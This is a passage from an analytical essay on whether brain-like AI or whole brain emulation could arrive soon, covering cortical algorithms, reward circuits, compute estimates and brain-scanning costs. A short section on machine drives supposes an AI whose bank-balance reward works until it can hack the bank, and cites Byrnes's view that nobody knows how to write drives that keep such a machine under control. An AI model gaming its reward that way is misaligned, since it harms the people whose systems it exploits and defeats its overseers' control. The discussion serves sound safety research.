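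But the last two decades of research are also what we would expect if Marcus and his co-authors are right that the cortex combines many different operations. Each research group would find a rule that worked in its own area, and nobody could combine the rules into one. So far, experiments have found two rules within one neuron and a third in the hippocampus. It's too early to say whether these are parts of one algorithm or the first of many separate rules.

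Hawkins's own revisions also weaken the case for a simple cortical algorithm. Each change had a good reason, and theories normally grow as people test them, but the algorithm he proposes has become longer every few years.

A lack of money and data will be a weaker explanation for failure from now on. Suppose that with the new instruments and Flourish's $500 million, researchers have a 60% chance of finding a simple algorithm in the next ten years if one exists. Someone who starts with a 44% credence that one exists should drop to about 24% after another decade of failure, a much bigger fall than the previous twenty years justified.

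## What else would have to be built once the algorithm was known?

If Flourish or anyone else found the cortex's learning algorithm, they would still need a source of rewards, a plan for connecting the cortical areas, and substitutes for the brain structures that work with the cortex. Then they would have to train the whole system.

### The parts that work with the cortex

The six-layered cortex depends heavily on four other structures. Neuroscientists disagree about the details of what each one does.

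| Structure | Main contribution | Does Byrnes think it learns from scratch? |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | Passes sensory signals to the cortex and carries signals between cortical areas | Not entirely, but he thinks it runs part of the cortical algorithm |
| Striatum | Learns to predict rewards and helps select actions | Yes |
| Hippocampus | Quickly stores memories of events and places | Yes, as part of the cortex |
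| Cerebellum | Makes movements smooth and well timed | Yes |

The cortex and striatum form loops. A patch of cortex sends signals to a patch of striatum, whose output returns to roughly the same patch of cortex through the thalamus and other structures. In Byrnes's account, the cortex generates possible thoughts and actions, and the striatum learns to predict how good they are.

The brain's learning machinery therefore probably includes several algorithms, even if the cortex has only one. Byrnes thinks the cortex is the hard part, because AI researchers already use methods similar to those of the other structures. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games gives this view some support. According to Asterisk, the program drew on neuroscience by replaying stored experiences, as the hippocampus seems to do, and by correcting its predictions of reward, as some dopamine neurons seem to do.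 But a builder would need versions of such methods that work with the cortical algorithm, and nobody can test whether they do until someone has that algorithm.

A builder might be able to leave out the cerebellum. A few people have been born without one and still learned to walk and talk, though late and clumsily.

### What the steering subsystem does

The cortex may run similar algorithms in squirrels and people, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to talk. Byrnes attributes much of the difference to the steering subsystem, which supplies different rewards in each species. In *Two subsystems* he compares this subsystem to "business logic", the part of a program that handles specific practical requirements, such as a line in tax software that attaches a certain form if a company is in California. An animal similarly needs rules for which muscles to contract when it vomits and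 what to do when it is cold.

If he is right, the steering subsystem should contain many specialised circuits. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which fits this prediction. This is only indirect evidence, since a region with more cell types doesn't necessarily do more jobs.

The steering subsystem also needs its own sensory processing, such as the brainstem circuit that mice use to detect approaching birds. The genome couldn't hardwire a reaction to birds through the visual cortex, because if the cortex learns from scratch, the neurons that come to represent a bird will differ from one mouse to another.

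Human motives are harder to explain in this way. A scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague, but no inherited circuit can detect colleagues. To explain such motives, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he expects to be mostly in the striatum. Each learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem from activity in the cortex.

His best-developed example is laughter. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling, and makes a baby laugh. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns in the cortex come just before laughter. As the child's understanding grows, these patterns can include jokes and social awkwardness, which the hypothalamus couldn't recognise by itself. There may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

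Songbirds provide some evidence that learned memories can affect rewards. A young bird memorises an older bird's song. When it then sings, certain dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to or further from the memory. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate.

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, finds the theory promising but says its details are far from validated. He says testing them would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. In 2014 he was one of the three researchers who doubted that a uniform cortical circuit could explain human abilities. He now thinks any brain-like AI would need at least a simple steering subsystem, and would also need something like Thought Assessors if its motives were to involve concepts it had learned.

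### Does an intelligent machine need drives?

Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* that the neocortex learns a model of the world that has no goals. He compares it to a map, which people can use to do good or harm. In his view, greed and the desire to survive come from the "old brain", his term for everything outside the neocortex, and an intelligent machine doesn't need them. He therefore rejects the idea that such machines might cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals.

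But Hawkins accepts that a useful machine needs some goals. He writes that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying around in the sunlight. He expects designers to provide goals and safety features, much as a car's designers provide automatic brakes.

Byrnes, who also thinks builders could omit most human drives, points out that high-functioning sociopaths can understand science and carry out elaborate plans, though they seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require those instincts, but sociopaths have plenty of other drives, so it doesn't show that a mind can work without any.

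Byrnes objects that Hawkins discusses the safety of a cortex on its own, when anyone building a useful machine will attach something that supplies goals. He also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins identifies "we" with the model in the neocortex and hopes that we can overcome the old brain, but a model without goals can't want to overcome anything. Byrnes concludes that people's noblest ambitions ultimately come from the steering subsystem, just as hunger does.

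Byrnes came to doubt that a cortex could become intelligent just by learning to predict, with no rewards at all, though at first he was enthusiastic about the idea for a month or two. A prediction of rain can turn out to be wrong. But if a system's predictions control its arm, it will be right whether it predicts "I will raise my arm" or "I will keep my arm still", so prediction errors can't teach it which to choose. They also can't teach it to choose "I will break this problem into parts" over "I will give up", whereas a reward for solving the problem would favour the first.

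Language models are a partial counterexample, since they learn a great deal just from predicting text. But AI companies now also train them with rewards for correct answers, which makes them better at problems that take many steps.

A simple reward can guide a complicated plan if the system learns which steps lead to it. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for a finished Mars colony. The colony needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs lubricant. If the robot multiplies the value by 0.9 for each step back from the goal, it will learn to value the oxygen machine at 0.9, the gear at 0.81 and the lubricant at about 0.73. The programmer doesn't have to mention lubricant, but still has to write code that recognises a finished colony. Byrnes calls how to do this an open question.

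Hawkins and Byrnes agree that a machine needs goals and that these needn't be human ones, but they disagree about how hard it is to choose safe goals.

Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem might be easy to build if the machine only has to be capable. AI researchers have already built forms of curiosity and used them to beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player has to explore a lot before earning any points. Byrnes thinks a machine would need inbuilt curiosity only early in training, because it would later learn that seeking information is useful. To draw the machine's attention to speech, a programmer could reward it whenever a separate program detected someone talking, and existing tools make such detection trivial. He says a competent researcher might get all this right after a couple of tries, or it might turn out to be extremely hard.

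Byrnes thinks a safe steering subsystem is much further away. For example, a reward for increasing a bank balance would work well until the machine could hack the bank. He says nobody knows how to write a drive that would reliably keep such a machine under control, and he expects developers to go ahead anyway. If they waited for a solution, brain-like AI could arrive much later than the rest of his argument suggests.

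### How much is in the wiring plan?

Even if every area runs the same algorithm, a builder has to decide which areas to connect. With 180 areas in a hemisphere, there are 180 × 179 = 32,220 possible one-way connections. At one bit each, recording which ones exist takes about four kilobytes. If each area also had 20 settings, such as the sizes of its layers, and each setting took 32 bits, the total would be about 18 kilobytes.

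The genome could easily hold the plan of connections, but that plan might still be longer than the learning algorithm. It is also far too long to guess, since there are 2³²²²⁰ possible sets of connections.

Some settings also change with age. A kitten that can't see through one eye for a few weeks early in life may never see well with it, while an adult cat whose eye is closed for much longer recovers. The equivalent in a program might be a learning rate that starts high and later falls, at different times in different areas. If the rate fell too early in one area, that area might stop learning before the areas that supply its input had learned anything useful.

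Training signals may differ between areas too. Byrnes thinks that only part of the learning machinery receives the main reward signal. In 2016 Marblestone suggested that evolution has given different parts of the cortex many specialised measures of error. If so, much of what makes people good at language might come from the training signals and the wiring plan, which someone with only the common algorithm would not have.

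Researchers could get some of the plan by measuring brains. Scans of living people show the large bundles of fibres between areas, but not which way the signals travel. Researchers can find the direction by injecting tracers into animals, but animals don't have human language areas.

Engineers could use a program to search for the rest of the design. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, two researchers at Google, used one to design and train 12,800 small networks for recognising images. The best performed about as well as the best human-designed networks. But those networks trained quickly, while the faults in a design for a human-level mind might not show until the mind had gone through years of simulated experience.

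The search would be much easier if many different plans worked, and there is reason to think they would. Some people have twice as many cortical neurons as others, and some children who have a stroke around birth develop normal language in the right hemisphere. Human intelligence evidently doesn't depend on an exact number of neurons or a single arrangement of areas. Builders could start with a rough plan from neuroscience and improve it, instead of searching blindly.

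### How much computing power is a childhood?

The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If each receives one spike per second on average, and a computer needs ten operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, simulating the brain would take 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so simulating a brain from birth to age 30 would take about 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, or 20 times as many.

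Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. His estimates based on the brain's mechanisms ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he thought there was less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of the detail inside a neuron matters.

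| Operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Compared with training GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/2,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/20 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 50,000 times |

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used 10²⁴ in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, but multiplied it by about 1,000. Part of her reasoning was that human inventions tend to be much less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes objects in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that this counts the inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a computer.

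Byrnes thinks the multiplier should be well below one, because brain-like AI would run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same calculation.

He is probably right about the double counting. But a multiplier below one also requires engineers to make the program learn as much from each hour of experience as a person does. Early versions might have poor settings and need far more experience.

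The system would need less computing power to run than to train. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on efficiency, a human-level AI could run on a single high-end gaming graphics card of the time. He treats 10¹⁴ operations per second, about what such a card can do, as a very conservative upper limit on what the AI would need. A commenter on the essay replied that the card reaches this speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers. Few neurons in the brain are active at any moment, so a program that imitated it might spend most of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory.

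### What does one successful run leave out?

The 10²⁴ figure is the computation needed to train a design that already works. Cotra noted that companies could have afforded the roughly $10 million this would have cost in 2019, and took the absence of transformative AI as evidence against the estimate. Byrnes replies that nobody could have spent the money on an algorithm that nobody had found. His reply is sound, but it also means that we can infer very little from the price of the final run about how hard it is to find the design.

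Evolution used an enormous amount of computation to find a working design. Cotra's report estimates that all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations, equivalent to 10¹⁷ human childhoods. Engineers should need far less computation, because they can work out why a design failed and change many things at once.

The amount of computation their search needed would depend mainly on how early they could recognise a bad design. If they tested 10,000 designs and stopped each test after 1% of a childhood, they would use 10²⁶ operations, or five times as many as it took to train GPT-4. If they had to run every test to adulthood, they would use 500 times as many as GPT-4's training did.

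Byrnes expects many small tests and perhaps only one or two full runs. He points to GPT-3, which he believes OpenAI trained in full only once, after choosing its settings from smaller experiments. But those experiments worked because such networks improve predictably with size, and nobody knows whether a cortical algorithm would do the same.

### Could it grow up faster than a child?

In 2021 Byrnes guessed that turning a researcher's rough code into an efficient industrial system would take three to six years. It took seven years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, to GPT-2, but he expected a new algorithm to take less time because the chips, money and trained engineers already exist. By January 2026 he expected scaling, debugging and training to add "only a couple years".

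This depends on training a mind much faster than a child grows up. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10²³ operations in 14 days. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days, and the system would get about 80 seconds of experience per second of training.

Communication between chips could make this impossible. In 2015 the research group AI Impacts estimated how fast a computer would have to pass messages to match the brain, and the best supercomputers were too slow to match even a brain running at normal speed. Byrnes thinks this estimate is too pessimistic, because most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most messages would stay within one chip. By his rough calculation, the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the AI Impacts figure.

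Training would be faster still if copies could learn separately and then combine what they had learned. In the comments under *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes and a reader discussed an example in which one copy reads about trucks, another watches a baking programme and a third builds a virtual sandcastle. Conventional networks can combine lessons from many examples at once, but people can't merge their memories. Byrnes assumed the worst case, in which brain-like AI couldn't merge its memories either.

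The experience also has to be available at high speed. Byrnes expects books, videos and virtual worlds to provide nearly all of it, with a little practice in the real world at the end. If Hawkins is right that the cortex learns through movement, videos will be less useful than Byrnes expects, because a recording doesn't change when the viewer moves. Virtual worlds do respond to movement, and engineers can speed them up.

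Conversations with people can only happen at human speed. If the system needed 10,000 hours of real conversation, and copies couldn't share what they learned, those conversations would take 417 days, about three times as long as the 140-day run. Without that limit, even five full runs, one after another, would take less than two years.

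## Could a whole brain be emulated before its learning algorithm is understood?

The makers of an emulation would copy an adult's brain, so the emulation wouldn't need a childhood. They would have to scan the brain to find out which neurons connect to which and how strongly. They would also have to work out the rules by which its cells respond to signals and change with experience, because a scan only shows the brain at one moment.

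*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to reproduce the original's behaviour, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model that has learned from someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or be able to say that it didn't.

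### Scanning a brain

The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which relies heavily on the report, estimates that the human brain's 86 billion neurons are connected by 170 trillion synapses. Recording what each synapse connects, where it is, and its type and strength would take roughly 100 bits, so the whole list would need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about two petabytes. That is a modest amount of data for a large computing company.

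The images needed to extract this list are far larger. To follow the thinnest fibres, a microscope has to distinguish points about 10 nanometres apart. A cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ cubes 10 nanometres wide, and the whole brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At one byte per cube, the images would take up 1.2 × 10²¹ bytes (1.2 zettabytes), more than half a million times as much as the list. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes in the report and half that in their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

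Electron microscopes can see this much detail, but only in extremely thin slices of tissue. In expansion microscopy, researchers instead soak the tissue in a gel that swells to about 20 times its original width, until an ordinary light microscope can see the synapses. They can also add dyes that show which receptor proteins a synapse has, which electron microscopes mostly can't show. The essay gives these estimates for scanning one human brain:

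| Method | Microscope-years |
|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at the speed researchers have demonstrated | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with much faster optics | 16,000 |

The figure for electron microscopy assumes that 20 microscopes could image a mouse brain in four years, and that a human brain is 2,400 times larger. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated five years for the mouse, which would raise the human figure to 240,000 microscopes. The figure of 900,000 extrapolates from an experiment that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. The lowest figure assumes optics 56 times faster. Such optics exist, but they don't yet resolve enough detail to trace every connection. If engineers solve that problem, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year for perhaps $4 billion, compared with about $100 billion for electron microscopy.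 The essay relies on the AI model Claude for many of these calculations, so they should be treated as rough.

Software then has to trace every fibre through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. Schons, who led the report *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), says a Google tool called PATHFINDER cuts this work by a factor of about 80. That would still leave nearly four billion hours, or two million people working full time for a year. Schons expects software to take over almost all of the work soon. The total cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 for small animals today. He calculates that it would have to fall to one cent for a human wiring map to cost a billion dollars.

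### Learning how the cells work

A neuron responds to its input within milliseconds. Its synapses can become stronger or weaker for a second or so after heavy use, and lasting changes in their strength develop over minutes or hours. The brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones over days and weeks. Biologists have good equations for the fastest of these processes and much poorer ones for the slowest.

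An emulator could leave out the slow processes and freeze the synapses at the strengths they had in the scan, so its makers wouldn't need to know the brain's learning algorithm. Such an emulation might respond sensibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories. Researchers disagree about whether it would count as an emulation. The online summary's minimum requirements include nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring and several types of cell, but not learning. Schons thinks any viable emulation has to include changes in the wiring.

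Modeling even the fast processes requires data, because the equations for a neuron contain hundreds of adjustable numbers, such as how quickly it recovers after firing. The best way to set them is to record the neuron in a living animal. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings per second. Schons thinks a full recording would need 200 readings per second from every neuron. For a human brain, that is 17.2 trillion readings per second, 860,000 times the rate in mice.

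Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. They propose to study small animals in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, learn to predict a cell's behaviour from its shape and molecules, and then apply the same method to scans of larger brains. Some evidence for this approach comes from Holler and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in the mouse touch cortex reliably predicts its strength. But knowing a synapse's current strength isn't enough to predict what would change it.

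Computing power is less of an obstacle. The online summary estimates that a human emulation would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate about five minutes of brain activity with 86 billion simplified neurons, at 1/120 of normal speed. But they had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and they gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary sheet for the report, the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

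### Worms, flies, fish and mice

Biologists now have about ten complete wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The best models of the worm control a virtual body and reproduce simple movements, but they can't learn. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes from the worm that a wiring map alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

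The failure to emulate the worm is weaker evidence against emulating a person than the worm's small size suggests, because the worm is an unusually awkward case. As it crawls, its head swings so fast that microscopes lose track of individual cells. Researchers have recorded about half its neurons when they hold it still, and less than a third when it moves freely. Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation", gave other reasons in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said that the worm's neurons don't fire spikes and that each does a complicated job of its own, and he compared the 302 neurons to 302 different brain regions.

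Koene suggested the fruit fly instead, and progress there has been faster. An adult fly has about 140,000 neurons. Researchers have now mapped a female's whole brain and a male's entire central nervous system. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the female map, with simple equations for each neuron. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as in real flies. The model also reproduced a circuit for grooming. But most of the virtual brain was inactive during these tests, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

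Researchers recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish during several tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. They expected to finish its wiring map in 2026. They would then have data on both structure and activity from the same animal, which nobody has for a whole fly.

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue, from the MICrONS project, covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be able to map a whole one by 2033. Schons thinks new methods could produce a complete map in about five years for $100 million. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years.

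### When could people emulate a human brain?

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish between 2029 and 2034. If that works, he thinks the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these dates optimistic and gives them wide error bars. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take another ten years and the human one another 20 to 50, which would put the first human emulation as late as the 2090s. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because tissue takes time to prepare and many steps must happen in order.

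Schons's dates are also for emulating a generic human brain. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they wouldn't have any particular person's memories or personality. Copying one person would be harder and would presumably happen later.

In 2014 Koene thought a fly brain would first be emulated between 2029 and 2031 at the earliest. That is close to Schons's current estimate, so the expected date hasn't slipped much in twelve years. Forecasts for human brain emulation have no such record, and the human brain has 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

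These estimates come from people who want emulation to succeed. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the report, owns shares in Eon Systems, a company that hopes to build emulations. But the report states plainly how much is missing, and people outside the field are unlikely to give earlier dates.

### How would you know that the copy works?

Koene used to emphasise that you could emulate a brain without knowing everything about it, as long as you knew the basic mechanisms and scanned enough detail to put the pieces together. In a later interview he called this "a bit naïve", because it assumes that you have collected the right data, converted them correctly and chosen the right model. You have to test each of these assumptions, and to test whether a model works like a human hippocampus, you need to know fairly well how the real one works.

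Koene thinks that to emulate a particular person, you need to understand how brains work in general, but not that person. A scan of their brain would then supply whatever makes them different from other people. This fits well with Byrnes's view that people share a learning algorithm and differ mainly in what they have learned.

You could try to avoid Koene's problem by testing whether the whole emulation talks and acts like Steve. But if it produces nonsense, you won't know from the test what went wrong. Suppose the model has 1,000 types of component, and you have a 99% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Real brains tolerate many small faults, so not every component has to be perfect. But you would still need to know which faults matter, and that is easier if you know what each part is for.

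Researchers can also test parts of an emulation by comparing them with recordings, which requires less theory. A model of the fly's feeding circuit passes if its neurons fire like real ones. This works best in small animals. In people, they can record single neurons only in tiny regions during medical treatment. For most of the human brain, the only available test may be whether an emulated circuit does what the real one is known to do.

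### Hidden chemistry

Byrnes reaches the same conclusion in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He argues that neurons use so many odd mechanisms that you are unlikely to find them all unless you know what you are looking for.

One example is the release of milk during nursing. Every few minutes during suckling, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus fires in unison and releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others wanted to know how the cells coordinate, since the input from suckling is irregular and no synapses or electrical junctions link the cells. In 2008, about twenty years after the experiments that defined the problem, Leng's group published a model that reproduced the pulses. In the model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, which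 normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue to other cells.

A wiring map lists only synapses, so it would omit these links, and the oxytocin cells in an emulation built from it would fire out of sync. Leng's group knew this was wrong because they knew about the pulses, but someone who didn't know what the cells were for might not notice. With that knowledge, a programmer could skip the chemistry and write a line of code that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

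Byrnes's other example comes from the cortex. An animal that eats a new food and feels sick a few hours later will then avoid that food. According to Byrnes, this doesn't happen if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In 2015, Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a possible explanation in the insular cortex. Two chemical processes start in its neurons 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight.

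Suppose an animal tastes something new at noon:

1. At 12:05 neither process has started, so a signal of nausea finds nothing to act on.
2. At 14:00 both processes are running, and nausea can create an aversion.
3. At 18:00 only the longer process is still running.
4. By the next day both have stopped.

A researcher trying to work out these neurons' learning rule might record what happens to them in the ten seconds before each change. The same signals would cause learning at 14:00 but not at 12:05. The researcher would see two identical trials with different results and might dismiss the difference as noise.

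Byrnes suspects that ordinary thought depends on mechanisms similar to the one that lets people learn to dislike a food, though he accepts that few people would care if an emulation lacked that particular ability. For example, he thinks it's easier to use an idea you last thought about three hours ago than one you last thought about yesterday. If he is right, an emulation without slow chemistry might have trouble doing a day's work.

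The example is also awkward for Byrnes, because a learning rule in the insular cortex that spans eight hours looks quite different from the rules other researchers have found in the motor cortex. He would probably call the delay a setting of the cortical algorithm. He may be right, but if many areas have such special arrangements, the algorithm will be harder to discover too.

### The case for copying without understanding

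Hanson thinks emulators can ignore most of this chemistry, because he expects the parts of a cell that carry signals to be fairly isolated from the rest. He points out that artificial ears and eyes already work without copying every molecule in the organs they replace. He adds that most signals in the brain are spikes, which are easy to identify.

Koene partly agrees. In 2014 he told MIRI that the brain does a lot to make itself predictable, for example by having many neurons carry the same signal. He also described Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, in which researchers record the spikes entering and leaving a piece of brain and find equations that predict the output from the input, without modeling what happens inside. Koene guessed that spikes would be enough to emulate much of the brain, and that only some parts would need more detail.

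The oxytocin cells show that those places exist. Byrnes also points to a large class of receptors that start chains of chemical reactions inside the cell. These reactions can change which genes are active, how the cell learns and what chemicals it makes, over almost any length of time. Hanson can accept this and reply that each cell type still has a limited number of important variables. He is probably right, but the people building an emulation would still need a way to find them.

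Artificial ears are also weaker evidence than they seem, because their designers knew what an ear does before they built one. Patients' brains can also learn to make sense of an imperfect signal, whereas an emulation with imperfect parts throughout would have no healthy brain to compensate for them.

In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Hanson says that people will understand how brain cells process signals "within a millennium at the most". This prediction supports the claim that emulation is possible, but someone could accept it and still expect brain-like AI hundreds of years earlier.

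An analogy with software also supports the idea that a brain could be copied before it is understood. If someone gives you a program that factorises large numbers, you can run it without knowing how it works. Converting it back into readable code and understanding the method could take much longer. Byrnes has used this example himself, but he replies that we know exactly what a processor does with each instruction. We don't have that knowledge of neurons. To run the brain's "program", people would first have to discover its instructions, which took twenty years for the oxytocin cells.

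### Training a network on brain recordings

Some researchers hope to avoid both the chemistry and the theory by using machine learning. They would record a person's brain activity and behaviour, and train a network to predict what comes next. The network could then keep running by taking its own predictions as input. AI companies already use a related method, called distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one.

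A commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* described a way to emulate mice, which a group at a workshop had called "lo-fi uploading". Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, and train a network to control a virtual mouse so that it behaved like the real one. They would then train a second network to predict the first one's weights from a scan of the mouse's brain. If this worked, they could turn new scans into working models without knowing how the brain functions.

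Byrnes objects that a recording can't capture memories the person doesn't recall while it is being made. The memory of a first kiss, for example, might be stored in someone's synapses but never affect their behaviour during the recording. The regions that produce emotions and drives are also hard to record because they lie deep in the brain.

A person's behaviour reveals far less information than the list of their synapses contains. As a rough estimate, suppose their speech and actions reveal 50 bits of new information per second. Over 30 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that is about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or one part in 500,000 of the information in the list. Much of the wiring may not matter to behaviour, so a network could still imitate the person well. But it would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, like the language model that learned from a diary.

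In principle, predicting the weights from a scan could supply the missing memories. But the network making the predictions would need many examples of brains that researchers had recorded in detail and then scanned, and the scan destroys the brain. Researchers could do this with thousands of mice, though it's hard to see how they could do it with people.

### What would people build on the way?

In 2026, some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI argued that partial brain emulations would be enough to produce brain-like AI. Before researchers can emulate a whole human brain, they will have accurate models of single neurons, then patches of cortex, then whole mouse brains. Each of these models would contain some of what makes brains intelligent, which AI developers could take and improve.

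Developers could give an emulated mouse brain a much larger cortex and train it like any other network, without caring whether the result resembled an animal. This counts against one reply, that an emulated mouse would only ever be as clever as a mouse. Researchers working on emulation would also bring brain-like AI sooner whenever they used machine learning to fill gaps in their data, since it's much easier to find a part that works than the one a human brain uses.

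Byrnes agrees that a project that succeeded in emulating a person would have produced dangerous AI abilities beforehand. He has also described why emulation might take years longer even if people already had a complete human wiring map when they worked out the brain's algorithms:

- Builders of brain-like AI can replace a part they don't understand with something artificial, but emulators have to copy the original.
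- The best way to run the algorithm on a chip may store memories differently from neurons, so emulators would have to translate them.
- Some of a person's memories may depend on information that the map doesn't contain, such as which genes are active in each cell.
- An adult brain has learned to control a particular body and may work badly without it.

The option to replace parts is probably the most important of these. If researchers understood 95% of the brain's learning machinery, they could try to build a useful AI by inventing the rest. But an emulation missing 5% of its mechanisms might not be the same person, and might not work.

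Byrnes thinks a complete wiring map alone would reveal little about how the cortex learns, because it mostly records what one brain has learned, and there are already tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. He expects a map to help more with the hypothalamus and brainstem. He estimates that these contain a few thousand groups of neurons with separate functions, and that researchers carefully study about ten of them a year, a rate at which covering them all would take centuries. Others fear that a published map would make partial emulations much easier, and Flourish is betting that maps will help it find the core algorithm. If Byrnes is right, mapping a human brain might not bring brain-like AI much closer, but the map alone wouldn't provide an emulation either.

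### Does cortical uniformity help emulators too?

If the cortex runs one algorithm, researchers could study one patch thoroughly and use it as a template for the rest. The essay estimates that a million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion. Suppose it takes a million measurements to work out the rules for one cortical area. If each of the 180 areas had its own rules, researchers would need 180 million measurements, which would cost perhaps $9 to $18 billion. If all the areas shared the same rules, they could spend $100 million on one area and a little more on checking the others.

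But a template of one cortical patch wouldn't reduce the work of scanning. If the cortex learns from scratch, the template would contain nothing about what a particular person knows, and researchers would still have to read that knowledge from trillions of synapses.

A builder of brain-like AI doesn't need the person's knowledge. Once the template included the rules for learning, someone could make a whole cortex out of copies of it, start with random connection strengths, and let it learn. They might not even need to understand the algorithm. The essay estimates that a human emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run and could run at up to five times normal speed. If the artificial cortex cost the same, 20 years of experience would take four years and cost $1.4 billion. For comparison, the essay's estimates for scanning one human brain with fast expansion microscopy range from about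 $1 billion to $4 billion. Early attempts would probably fail, which would add to the cost. Someone who did understand the algorithm could write a more efficient version and train it much faster.

The template also wouldn't cover the hypothalamus and brainstem, which nobody thinks are uniform. Anyone emulating a brain would have to model the thousands of cell groups in these regions accurately enough to preserve the person's motives. Builders of brain-like AI could write simpler rewards instead.

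If the whole cortex uses one learning rule, emulators save a lot of money, but theorists trying to understand the rule benefit more. If the cortex had dozens of learning rules, both projects would be harder, but emulators might gain an advantage because they could measure and copy each rule, while theorists would have to make sense of them one at a time.

Whole brain emulation could also come first if its developers accepted an emulation that could not learn. They would need cheap scanning and accurate models of how neurons respond over a few seconds, but they could ignore how synapses change. The result might be a copy of a person who could recognise old friends and answer a question but would not remember meeting anyone new.

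## Would brain-like AI still be early, given the pace of other AI?

Schons's optimistic date for a human brain emulation is the late 2040s, so brain-like AI could take another twenty years and still arrive before emulation. But AI that draws little on the brain is progressing much faster than emulation.

### What dates have people given?

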